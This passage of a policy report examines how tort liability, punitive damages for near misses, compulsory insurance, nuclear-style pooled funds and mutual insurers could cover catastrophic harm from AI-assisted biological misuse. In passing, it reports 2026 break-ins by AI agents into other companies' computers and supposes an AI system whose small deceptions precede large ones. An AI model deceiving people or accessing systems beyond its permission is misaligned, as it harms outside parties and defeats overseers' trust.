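The proposal works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. The laboratory example assumes 10,000 near misses for every pandemic. If there were only ten, each award would have to be $1.6 trillion. A $10 billion insurance policy could cover the award only if there were at least 1,600 near misses for every pandemic.

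Nobody knows the true ratio for AI-assisted biology, and it probably differs between accidents and attacks. An honest researcher's mistake might well infect one or two people before it infected millions, and those people could sue. But some of the most alarming incidents injure nobody. The improved drains contained the November 2007 release at Merial's plant, so no farmer had a claim. If the police arrested the malicious client in the running example the day before he released his pathogen, everyone would know how close he had come, but C<sub>P</sub> would be zero and so would the award. A government could fine the developer for its part in the plot, but it would be using public law to do so.

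A failed attack that hurt a few people would fit the proposal better. For instance, a court could have treated the anthrax letters as a near miss for a much larger attack. Even then, Maureen Stevens could not have recovered punitive damages from the United States, because the federal statute she sued under bars them.

The 2026 break-ins by AI agents are better candidates for punitive damages, but mainly as near misses for a catastrophic cyberattack. Teaching an agent to stay out of other companies' computers would probably do little to stop a model from helping with virology, so the risk of a pandemic would carry little weight in setting the damages.

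Biological near misses would often happen in a laboratory, so it is not obvious who should pay. Weil told AXRP that his approach could apply to laboratories that make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, where existing regulation does not displace tort claims. He would accept that such work should stop if it became too expensive to insure, unless its expected value justified the cost. But a small contract laboratory could not pay $1.6 billion after a near miss, just as it could not pay for a pandemic. Deterrence would then depend on the insurance requirement, or on proof that the developer's model had contributed to the accident.

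Weil argues that punitive damages can deter developers who expect near misses, even if few occur. A company that believes a lawsuit is likely may take enough care to prevent one. He also thinks that even if one model gives no warning, a slightly different version might. This is plausible for an AI system that misbehaves on its own, since small deceptions may come before large ones, but it is much less convincing for a patient attacker who means to strike only once. Weil accepts that if such warnings are unlikely, governments may need to approve models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

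### What a jury would have to estimate

To calculate N, a jury would have to decide how large a reasonable developer would have thought the risk was when it trained or released the model. Weil suggests that experts list the ways the model could cause a catastrophe. For each, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it, and another the chance that a capable model would do it. Adding up the expected harms gives a minimum for N, because the experts may have missed some of the ways.

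In the biological case, the second probability depends mostly on how many users want to start an epidemic and how many of those have a laboratory. Tests of the model can't measure either number. The evidence on capability is also weak, as the inconclusive trial with laboratory novices showed. In the laboratory example, an expert who put the risk at one in a million would support an award of $160 million, and one who put it at one in 10,000 would support $16 billion.

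Weil replies that juries already choose between experts, and that random errors do not matter much if they average out. A developer deciding whether to release a model responds to the award it expects. But errors stop averaging out when a company cannot pay the larger awards. Suppose the correct award is $1.6 billion, and half of juries would award $200 million and half $3 billion. A developer worth $2 billion could pay only $2 billion of the larger award, so it would pay $1.1 billion on average.

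Weil also points out that any policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the danger, and that a regulator has to make one before anything has gone wrong. A jury at least knows how the system failed. Weil warns against giving this knowledge too much weight, because the developer did not have it at the time, though the failure may show what the developer should have known. A fixed schedule of damages is one way to limit the jury's discretion. The economist Robin Hanson proposed damages that rise with the number of items an incident matches on a list of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds Hanson's list arbitrary, but would accept a better formula written into a statute.

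N also depends on which losses are counted. If it includes only what victims could have recovered in court, it excludes the lost income of healthy businesses and falls from $160 million to about $85 million. It would fall further because almost no American state lets a family claim what a dead person's life was worth to that person. Weil wants legislatures to change that rule.

### The constitutional limit

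The US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits punitive damages, and Weil concedes that courts have been reluctant to allow awards many times larger than the victim's loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards would be constitutional if the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages exceeded single digits. The $1.6 billion award in the laboratory example is 320 times the worker's loss. A limit of nine to one would reduce it to $45 million.

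Weil notes that some precedents support high ratios. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) may help his argument most. In that case, the Court upheld a $10 million award on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that it had meant potential harm to the plaintiff, and that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Nearly all the harm in N would fall on such people.

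Weil thinks a statute would have a better chance of being upheld than a judge-made rule, because it would give developers fair notice of what they might owe. But the Court in *Philip Morris* was also concerned that a defendant cannot answer claims on behalf of people who are not in court, and a statute would not obviously fix that. Unless the Supreme Court changed its approach, awards as large as Weil's proposal requires would probably not survive.

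### Preventing the lawsuit without preventing the pandemic

A developer might prevent small incidents without reducing the large risk. For instance, it could improve the model's advice on laboratory hygiene, which would prevent many infections but not hinder a malicious client. Weil says this possibility worries him, and he designed his formula to remove the reward for it. If the developer halves the chance of an accident to 5% without reducing the risk of a pandemic, C<sub>T</sub> falls to $250,000, the award doubles to $3.2 billion, and the expected punitive payment stays at $160 million. If courts instead calculated C<sub>T</sub> from the harm actually done, the award would be $160 million whatever the chance of an accident, so halving that chance would halve the expected payment.

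Even the correct calculation fails if near misses become very rare. With a 1% chance of an accident, the award would be $16 billion. A developer worth $3 billion could pay only that much, so its expected payment would be $30 million instead of $160 million. A developer that prevented every small incident would pay no punitive damages at all. A developer awaiting a ruinous judgment also has little left to lose, and Ramakrishnan warns that it may take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

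Hiding a danger may also be cheaper than removing it. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) raise the worry about discouraging safety tests that Ramakrishnan later stressed. They mention strict liability as a possible remedy, since a victim would no longer need the developer's records to prove carelessness. Under Weil's scheme, however, those records would help experts to estimate N. Weil would count risks the developer should have known about, which makes ignorance a poor defence, but the results of tests that nobody ran are hard to quantify. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages against developers that fail to look for and disclose harm, or to employ independent investigators, but he doubts that this would be enough.

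### Should tort law lead or fill gaps?

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. They see lawsuits as a way to fill the gap until effective regulation arrives, and to supplement it afterwards. Besides the problem of harms larger than a company's assets, they point out that most cases settle, so judges develop the law slowly. They also worry that liability's deterrent effect depends on the developer's own estimate of the danger. The companies most eager to release a model may be those that most underestimate its risks, and regulation would bind them whatever they believe.

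Weil would rely mainly on tort law. His main argument is that regulators can require known precautions, but nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe. A developer that must pay for the remaining risk has a reason to invent new precautions, or to delay a release until they exist. He would have legislatures announce the rules in advance because courts are slow, and make managers satisfy an insurer because they may be overconfident. Where AI benefits people who don't pay for it, he would subsidise those benefits directly rather than excuse developers from paying for harm. He accepts some regulation, but wants any new law to state that it leaves tort claims intact.

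The argument from knowledge is weaker for biology than for AI in general. Governments can already require checks on DNA orders and license laboratories, without anyone needing to understand how a model works. The argument is stronger for deciding how far to restrict a model's answers, where the developer knows most.

The two positions are also closer in practice than they first appear. Under Weil's insurance requirement, an official would estimate the worst harm each model could do, and a developer without enough cover could not release the model. This is close to licensing, and Weil calls it "a bit of a hybrid".

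In September 2024, Ramakrishnan wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better tool. He now says that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging and that governments can no longer rely mainly on penalties after the event. Weil's view has changed less. A talk that Harvard College (2026) listed for February 2026 presented the same combination of strict liability, insurance and punitive damages.

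### The limits Weil concedes

*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) describes several problems that Weil's proposal would not solve. The first is that developers will do too little safety research, even if they expect to pay for all the harm they cause. When one developer finds a better way to stop a model from helping with weapons, its rivals can often copy the idea without paying. Weil suggests prizes and public subsidies to encourage this research.

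Some contributions to a disaster are also too indirect for a lawsuit. If one company publishes information that lets its competitors catch up, a leading developer may rush out a model with weak safeguards. Victims could sue the developer, but not the company that published the information.

Strict rules in one country may drive AI development to another. Victims could still sue a foreign developer in their own country's courts, but they might find no assets in that country to seize, much as Missouri has struggled to collect from China. Weil proposes a treaty under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, but he doubts that the United States and China would agree to one.

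Liability also has little influence on governments, which are often immune from suit and respond more to politics than to costs. This matters for biology because states run many of the laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, and for AI if a government takes over the leading developers. A private developer may be unable to stop a foreign government from stealing its model, however much it expects to pay in damages. Weil thinks preventing such theft may require security regulations and direct help from the developer's own government.

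## What insurers will and will not cover

Weil's plan assumes that a developer can find an insurer. But insurers choose their customers. Before accepting a risk, they want to know that premiums will cover the likely claims and that they could still pay all claims in an unusually bad year.

### What makes a risk insurable

An insurer that covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1% chance a year of a fire that does $200,000 of damage, expects about 100 fires and $20 million of claims a year. If the fires are independent, meaning one does not make another more likely, total claims will be within 10% of that figure in about two years out of three, and the insurer needs little spare capital. If the only danger were instead a single event with a 1% chance each year of burning down all 10,000 houses, expected claims would still be $20 million a year, but the insurer would need access to $2 billion. If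 investors wanted 8% a year for putting that sum at risk, premiums would have to raise another $160 million a year.

Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI. His paper *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists the usual criteria for an insurable risk. There should be many separate and similar exposures, losses should be accidental and have a clear time, place, amount and cause, the chance of loss should be calculable, and premiums should be affordable. Insurers also need a limit on their total possible payout.

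For an insurer, a pandemic is like a fire that burns every house at once, because it causes losses in most countries within months. Its frequency is also hard to estimate. Insurers can study millions of past car accidents, but natural pandemics happen only a few times a century, and there is no record from which to estimate how often somebody will engineer one. The losses could also exceed insurers' capital. Trout estimates that all American property and casualty insurers, which cover damage and liability, have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital, while the $16 trillion estimate for COVID-19 is nearly 15 times as much. An insurer can limit what each policy pays, but that leaves the rest of the loss uncovered, and thousands of policies could reach their limits together in a pandemic.

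Life insurers nevertheless came through COVID-19 fairly well. According to Trout, this was because they already included epidemics in their models and some regulators make them hold capital against epidemics. It also helped that a life policy pays a fixed sum and that COVID-19 mostly killed older people, who tend to have less life insurance. A pathogen that killed people of working age could cost these insurers far more.

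### Claims and exclusions after COVID-19

Business-interruption insurance replaces income that a company loses when it has to close, typically after a fire or flood. In 2020, owners whose businesses had closed under government orders claimed on these policies. Insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some believed their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise.

Most American courts sided with the insurers. The standard policy requires direct physical loss or damage, and judges generally held that a virus does not damage a restaurant in this sense. Many policies also contained a virus exclusion, introduced in 2006 after the SARS outbreak by the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers.

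Some British policies covered closures caused by an infectious disease near the premises. The UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, brought a test case on a sample of wordings, and in January 2021 the UK Supreme Court decided most of it in favour of policyholders. The insurers had argued that local infections made no difference, because the government would have imposed the same national restrictions without them. The court held that every case of the disease contributed equally to those restrictions, so one case within the distance named in the policy was enough to trigger cover.

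These owners recovered the kind of loss for which tort law had denied compensation to the farmers whose herds the Pirbright virus never reached. An insurer can agree to cover pure economic loss for a premium, but it can also stop offering the cover when the policy is up for renewal.

Many insurers excluded losses from communicable disease. In 2020 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents firms that underwrite insurance at Lloyd's of London, published model clauses for this purpose. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, put similar clauses in their own contracts, so an insurer that continued to cover the risk might have had to bear all of it.

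Liability policies can contain such an exclusion too. A standard American form, available since 2009, removes cover for injuries that arise from transmitting a communicable disease, even if the policyholder carelessly failed to prevent its spread. If the contract laboratory in the running example had this form in its policy, its insurer would probably pay nothing to people infected outside the laboratory.

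Some cover for pandemics remains. Life insurance generally still pays when someone dies of an epidemic disease, and an American laboratory's workers' compensation policy would normally cover a technician infected at work. Businesses that want protection for lost income usually need a specialist policy with a fixed maximum, and insurers can stop offering this cover after a large claim. The All England Club had bought pandemic insurance for years and collected more than £100 million when it cancelled the 2020 Wimbledon championships, but it could not get the same cover for 2021. A policy that replaces the buyer's own income also does not pay tort claims that strangers bring against the buyer.

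### The market for AI cover in 2026

Insurers already carry a lot of AI risk they never meant to take on. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk covered by insurance is in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in the Hindustan Times. A developer sued over an outbreak might argue that such a policy covers the claim, and Trout notes that courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the customer's favour.

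Insurers have started to remove this accidental cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office, released optional exclusions for generative AI, which includes chatbots. AI Central's *The coverage gap* explains that one form, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury as well as claims such as defamation, while another, CG 40 48, leaves bodily injury covered. If a developer's policy included CG 40 47, the insurer could refuse to pay people who fell ill because a chatbot had helped the client. Verisk is considering a further exclusion for AI agents.

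AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions, AI Central reports. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that American regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have filed. Insurers can choose whether to use an approved form, so this figure does not show how many policies now exclude AI.

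Policies written specifically for AI have low limits. Munich Re, a reinsurer, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of Testudo, a British AI insurer, told the Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist.

Nearly everyone describing this market has a commercial interest in it. Testudo and AIUC benefit when developers worry about gaps in their insurance. Marsh, the largest broker, earns money by finding cover for clients and has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". Insurers that call AI unpredictable may want to charge more for it. Even so, the Munich Re figure is the limit of a policy the company sells, and Lewin-Smith, who says nobody can sell multibillion-dollar cover, would presumably prefer to sell it.

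Allen (2026) worries in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that businesses will hesitate to use AI they cannot insure. For biological risk, a greater concern may be that a rich developer releases its model without coverage. An exclusion would then remove the insurer's financial reason to check the developer's safeguards.

### Insurers as private regulators

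Insurers have a reason to prevent accidents they would have to pay for. They can charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them, inspect customers' work, or make a safeguard a condition of the policy. Cyber insurers, for example, often require multi-factor authentication. American malpractice insurers worked with anaesthetists to learn from past claims, and gave discounts of 15–25% to those who adopted safer practices. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about one patient in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues report that this work is widely regarded as a major reason for the fall, though not the only one.

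Insured customers may skimp on precautions their insurer cannot observe. Shavell identified this problem, which economists call moral hazard. An insurer may also find it cheaper to reduce what a customer owes than to reduce the harm. Trout cites research on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who buried damaging information.

David Sacks has suggested that insurance could strengthen the voluntary safety agreement that leading AI companies signed in September 2026. If staff reported a safety problem under that agreement, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover executives' personal liability. That risk might lead executives to fix safety problems, or to stop staff from reporting them.

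### Trout's conditions, applied to biological misuse

Insurers can improve on a developer's own decisions only if something distorts those decisions. Trout finds several distortions among frontier developers. They are racing for market share, their safety research also benefits their rivals, and their founders may be overconfident. Smaller developers also could not pay for a large disaster.

How far insurance corrects these distortions depends on how much the insurer would have to pay. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, even by combining policies. In the earlier example, a $2 billion precaution reduced the chance of a $16 trillion pandemic by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would lower the expected payment on $20 billion of cover by only $20 million, so the insurer could not offer a discount close to the precaution's cost. Insurance could have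 more influence on a start-up with $1 billion of assets. Uninsured, it would spend at most $1 million on the same reduction in risk, but with $20 billion of cover it could save up to $20 million in premiums.

Trout limits his case to accidents because people cannot insure themselves against liability for their own deliberate attacks, and he writes that "insurers will never replace the police". An honest researcher's mistake is an accident. An attack by a malicious client is partly an accident from the developer's point of view, since the developer did not intend it. An insurer could require the developer to vet customers and filter biological questions. But Trout warns that better security at one company can make another a more attractive target. The malicious client might move to a competitor with weaker safeguards, or to a downloaded model whose user has no insurer.

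In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (2024), Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, including staff of a Japanese insurer, doubt that terrorists would be deterred by damages they could never pay. Insurance can therefore influence an attack only through the companies whose services the attacker uses.

Of those companies, the frontier developers suit insurers best. Insurers work harder to prevent losses at large businesses that can supply good data, and industry sources told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million. A small DNA supplier or contract laboratory would probably receive less scrutiny, even though it handles the physical material.

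Insurers also need clear and stable law to estimate what a customer might owe, and the law on AI misuse is still unsettled. Trout prefers strict liability, because under a negligence rule an insurer can save money by disputing fault. An insurer that dominates its market may resist better safety standards, since courts often judge negligence by what the industry normally does. Claims may arrive years after the careless act, as they did with asbestos, and by then the developer may have changed insurers or gone out of business.

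Trout finds that insurers price risks fairly well when they know about them but cannot measure them precisely, and do badly with risks they have not considered. Insurers have heard of engineered pandemics, and a life insurer's epidemic model could help estimate how far a given pathogen would spread, but not how often somebody would release one. Insurers often respond to a new risk by selling small policies and using the resulting claims to set prices, but this does not work when the first claim could come from a pandemic.

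Specialist insurers have the best records of preventing losses, especially mutuals, which their customers own. A dominant insurer also has more reason to pay for safety research, because less of the benefit goes to competitors. Some of today's AI insurers are specialists, but none offers enough cover for a pandemic.

Trout doubts that the market will meet these conditions on its own. Like Weil, he would require frontier developers to carry insurance, with limits of perhaps $2 billion or more. He would prohibit policies from excluding biological weapons, an exclusion he expects insurers to make if the law lets them. He would also prohibit developers from using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, since a captive would do little to challenge the parent's judgment. From conversations with insurers, he expects annual premiums of 6–10% of the limit for cover of a few hundred million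 dollars, and too few willing insurers for limits much above $500 million. The government would then have to push developers or insurers to form a pool. Trout's employer could benefit from such a mandate, though he says it did not fund the paper.

### The limits of private capital

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could bear a catastrophe costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though it would strain them. Elsewhere they set the limit at $50 billion and place AI-enabled bioterrorism above it. They also expect insurers to struggle to price or control criminal misuse of any size. They are more hopeful about businesses that use AI agents, and believe these businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.

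Employees of insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the paper, though not all of them endorse every claim, and AIUC employs the lead author. People who want the market to grow have little reason to understate how much loss it can cover, so their ceiling is more likely to be too high than too low. Even $50 billion is about 0.3% of the estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States.

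Insurance that covers losses only up to a limit could still reduce the risk of a pandemic. If a laboratory accident could infect a few dozen people and lead to $500 million of claims, the laboratory's insurer would want better containment, which would also make a larger outbreak less likely. The insurer would have less reason to pay for a safeguard that matters only against an attacker planning to infect millions.

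Trout and colleagues suggest covering losses above the ceiling through industry pools and government backstops. They also suggest that governments give insurers summary scores from classified tests of how much AI models help with biological weapons, because no private evaluator could produce that information. Private cover below the ceiling would then depend partly on government testing.

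## The nuclear model: capped liability, pooled funds and a state backstop

Trout and colleagues suggest industry pools and government backstops for losses too large for private insurers. The American nuclear industry has relied on such arrangements since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Companies had hesitated to build reactors because one accident could lead to claims worth more than everything they owned, and no insurer would cover claims of that size. The law was meant to ensure that money was available to the public after an accident and to remove an obstacle to private investment, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report to Congress by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021).

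### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for an accident

A reactor's owner must first buy private liability insurance for the site. The requirement is now $500 million, the most available on the market, and only one pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, offers it. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million a site, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. That is about 0.3% of the limit, whereas Trout expects AI developers to pay 6–10% for cover of a few hundred million dollars.

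If claims exceed $500 million, the owners of all the other reactors have to help pay. Each owes up to about $158 million per reactor, whether or not it had anything to do with the accident. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the total available is

(95 × $158 million) + $500 million ≈ $15.5 billion.

If even that looks too little, the owners may have to pay 5% more, which raises the total to about $16.3 billion.

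Nobody sets this second layer of money aside in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, an owner must pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, or about $2.3 billion across the whole industry. At that rate, collecting the full amount would take more than six years. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes the original scheme, in which private insurance covered only the first $50–65 million and the federal government guaranteed the next layer. Payments from other owners have since replaced that guarantee for large reactors.

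After a severe release of radiation, which the Act calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the owner must give up most of its legal defences. It can't argue, for instance, that it took reasonable care, so its liability is close to strict. Victims still have to prove that radiation from the accident caused their illness.

The Act also channels claims to the owner, which must take on all liability to the public even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Victims therefore don't have to work out who was at fault before they know whose insurance will pay. Channelling would have spared the Pirbright farmers that problem. The owner's insurance also covers accidents that thieves or saboteurs cause. Because claims go to the owner, ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

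Once payments pass 15% of the available money, a federal court has to approve a plan for who gets paid first. If damages exceed the cap, the owners owe nothing more, and Congress must consider whether victims need further help. The Act does not guarantee that help or specify a source of funding for it.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million of cover available and were ready to pay by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return whatever they did not spend, and some did. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over residents' economic losses. English courts refused to compensate economic losses of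 this kind after the Pirbright escapes.

The insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs, which was roughly half the cover available. Part of the litigation lasted until 2003. The Congressional Research Service reports that no American accident since has exhausted a site's private insurance. The other owners have therefore not yet had to contribute.

The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, was far more expensive. Damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Japanese law did not cap the liability of the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, but it required the company to hold only 120 billion yen of cover for the plant, then about $1.5 billion, or less than 2% of the damage. The company could not pay the rest, so the Japanese government provided money and took majority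 control of the company in 2012.

If an accident like Fukushima happened at an American site, liability would be capped at $47.8 billion, because each of the three reactors would trigger its own round of payments from the industry. That cap is about half of what Fukushima cost.

### A subsidy or a guarantee

Critics call the cap a subsidy. A company that will never pay the full cost of the worst accidents buys less insurance than it otherwise would, sells its electricity for less than the true cost, and may build reactors that society would be better off without. Supporters reply that the Act assures victims a source of money, which an ordinary lawsuit might not, and gets it to them sooner.

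Both can be right. The cap makes a difference only when the harm exceeds $16.3 billion and the owner has assets worth more than that. For a smaller owner, the Act increases what victims can collect, because the owners of 94 other reactors contribute. Fukushima suggests that removing the cap would not by itself provide the money to pay for harm above it. But the cap is presumably worth something to nuclear companies, since they lobby to keep it and still regard it as a prerequisite for building new reactors in the United States.

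A more serious weakness for deterrence is that owners pay an equal share for every reactor, whether or not it had the accident. A company whose only reactor fails owes about 1% of the second layer, so it saves only about a cent for each dollar of harm it prevents in that layer. It has other reasons to be careful, since it could lose the reactor, the income from it and its licence.

### Cover as a condition of a licence

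Liability has always worked alongside regulation to control nuclear risk. The Act (text on OpenJurist) instructs the NRC to require both layers of cover from its licensees, so a large commercial reactor cannot legally operate without them. The NRC also sets safety rules. After Three Mile Island, it began to require owners to insure their own sites, now for at least $1.06 billion, in case they could not afford the clean-up.

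The accident also frightened the rest of the industry. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. In December 1979, the reactor owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and share good practice. INPO's influence depends partly on insurance, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that the utilities own, requires its members to join INPO.

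INPO's effectiveness also depends on the regulator. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a case in which a utility ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of showing them to the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Commentators have found INPO very effective, but it works alongside a public agency that can shut a plant, so its record is not evidence of how private inspectors would fare without one.

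American frontier developers face no comparable federal licensing requirement. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece published by Common Dreams in October 2026, argued that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. For catastrophic risks, it called for licences, independent tests and the legal power to stop an activity, as well as liability and financial backstops.

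### Trout's compulsory insurance

Trout would adapt the nuclear rules to what he calls "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the size of the loss or by whether a biological weapon was involved. The developer would have to carry insurance and would be strictly liable up to a cap, and no one else would be liable to the victims. He limits the proposal to catastrophes that insurers could still cover.

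His argument for a cap starts from the judgment-proof problem. A developer's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap well above those assets, together with compulsory insurance, would increase the money available to meet its obligations. Without a cap, insurance premiums would be prohibitive. He also thinks raising the cap far above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful.

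Rising valuations have weakened this argument. In 2024 a $200 billion cap was far above what Anthropic was worth. By October 2026 the company was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to a New York Times report that Common Dreams cites. If a disaster destroyed three-quarters of that value, the company would still be worth $500 billion, and the cap would shield $300 billion of it from claims. To satisfy Trout's condition, the cap would have to rise well beyond $200 billion, but he has since estimated that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of insurance.

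He argues more convincingly about what insurers would do with the risk they did accept. They would have to pool their money to cover a risk this large, as nuclear insurers do through American Nuclear Insurers. A single pool would have more reason than competing insurers to pay for safety research, and customers legally required to insure could not easily avoid its inspections. Regulators could control its prices, or developers could form a mutual to compete with it.

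Making the developer exclusively liable for a biological disaster is harder to defend than making a nuclear operator exclusively liable, because the operator controls the reactor. In the running example, the developer would owe the victims all of the compensation and the contract laboratory would owe nothing, although only the laboratory can lock up the pathogen. Channelling claims to the laboratory would be closer to the nuclear model, but a small laboratory has little money. Keeping both liable would preserve the laboratory's reason to be careful, but would allow the disputes over fault that channelling avoids.

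### A government indemnity with a price

Some people in the AI industry want the federal government to provide a liability backstop, the Hindustan Times reports. Tran objects that such schemes can leave profits with private companies while the public bears the losses. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout tries to address this by charging developers in advance. The government would indemnify them against catastrophic claims, and they would have to pay a fee for each training run above a set amount of computing. A one-in-100,000 chance of a pandemic costing $16 trillion, for instance, would add $160 million to the fee.

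The government would estimate how bad each disaster would be and survey experts, including the developers, about how likely it was. To reward honest answers, Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, and an answer scores higher if it is more common than the group predicted. If 30% of experts put a risk above one in 10,000 and the group predicted only 10% would, that answer scores well. Honesty is an expert's best strategy only if most of the others are honest too. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so most respondents would be independent, and the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

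The experts would still have little data, and the result would also depend on the survey questions. Trout criticises the old nuclear indemnity fees because they depended on a plant's maximum power, which gave an operator no reason to run it more safely. Yet in his sample question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing. If the fee depended only on that estimate, a developer with excellent biological safeguards would pay as much as a careless one that used the same amount of computing. The survey would also have to cover each developer's safeguards.

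Some of the fees would pay for safety research through quadratic financing, in which a project's total funding equals the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project receives $16 million, because (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = 16. If one developer gives the whole $4 million, the project receives only $4 million. The formula directs public money to research that several developers find useful, which is the kind each would otherwise leave to the others. Developers could cheat by secretly funding one another's projects, so the programme would need rules against collusion.

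### Making rivals pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Ben Gil Friedman (2025) proposes a scheme modeled on the funds that pay an insolvent insurer's customers. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to cover the shortfall. Riskier developers would owe more, under a formula that might include computing power, the number of parameters in their models and AI revenue.

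Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others, share safety tools and agree on minimum standards. Friedman would exempt such agreements from antitrust law. He would normally require a developer to exhaust its own assets before drawing on the pooled funds, to discourage it from taking risks with its rivals' money. He allows for exceptions, since the failing company might be close to a breakthrough in safety, or a less scrupulous buyer might acquire its technology.

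The plan works only if courts hold the first developer liable, as Friedman acknowledges, and that is doubtful for biological misuse. His formula also tracks a developer's size more closely than the danger it poses, so a developer that filtered biological questions carefully could owe more than a smaller rival that answered them all. After a pandemic traced to an AI model, all the developers' share prices might collapse just when the fund needed their money. By contrast, after an accident at one nuclear reactor, reactors elsewhere could keep earning money.

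The developers could instead own an insurer together. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani propose such a mutual, which would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. They argue that most lawsuits end in settlements that lawyers draft, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. Kvist co-founded AIUC, Trout's employer, which has a stake in the AI insurance market.

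Shipowners have run mutuals of this kind since 1855. According to *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026), their twelve clubs cover more than 90% of the world's large commercial ships and insure only ships that meet safety standards. The clubs share any claim above $10 million, buy reinsurance up to $3.1 billion, and can call on their members for a total of roughly $9 billion. The paper proposes similar pools for AI in finance, healthcare and hiring. These would pay victims without proof of fault, then recover the money from members whose negligence caused the loss.

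A mutual insurer is only as strict as its members want it to be. Shipowners accept inspections because they expect to pay for one another's wrecks every year. AI developers don't face regular claims for biological harm, so they may have less reason to accept inspections. A mutual that expelled a careless developer might also lose that developer's premiums to another insurer, unless the law made membership compulsory.

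### Funds that cross borders

Many victims of a pandemic would live in countries where the responsible companies have no offices or assets. International nuclear treaties offer a model for compensating them. Under the Paris Convention, the operator's insurance must provide at least €700 million, the operator's country at least €500 million more, and the member states together another €300 million. Claims generally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened. Tran also points to the no-fault fund for people injured by COVID-19 vaccines that international agencies distributed. The fund could pay claimants in war zones and in countries whose courts barely functioned.

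The United States belongs to a separate treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which would provide up to about $57 million in additional compensation after an American accident. American law requires companies that supply nuclear equipment and services to pay the country's own contribution. An AI treaty could similarly charge developers instead of taxpayers, which would partly answer Tran's objection to public funding. But in early 2025, ten years after the treaty took effect, the Department of Energy was still working on a formula for dividing the contribution among suppliers.

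Countries would also argue over who should join and pay. Members of the Paris Convention and the Vienna Convention had no claim on one another's schemes until the late 1980s, and China runs reactors outside both. Countries with small nuclear industries have questioned why they should pay for larger and riskier ones abroad. Tran expects a similar dispute over AI, and expects rivalry between the United States and China to make agreement harder. A fund without those two countries would leave out many leading AI developers.

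### Where the analogy fails for biology

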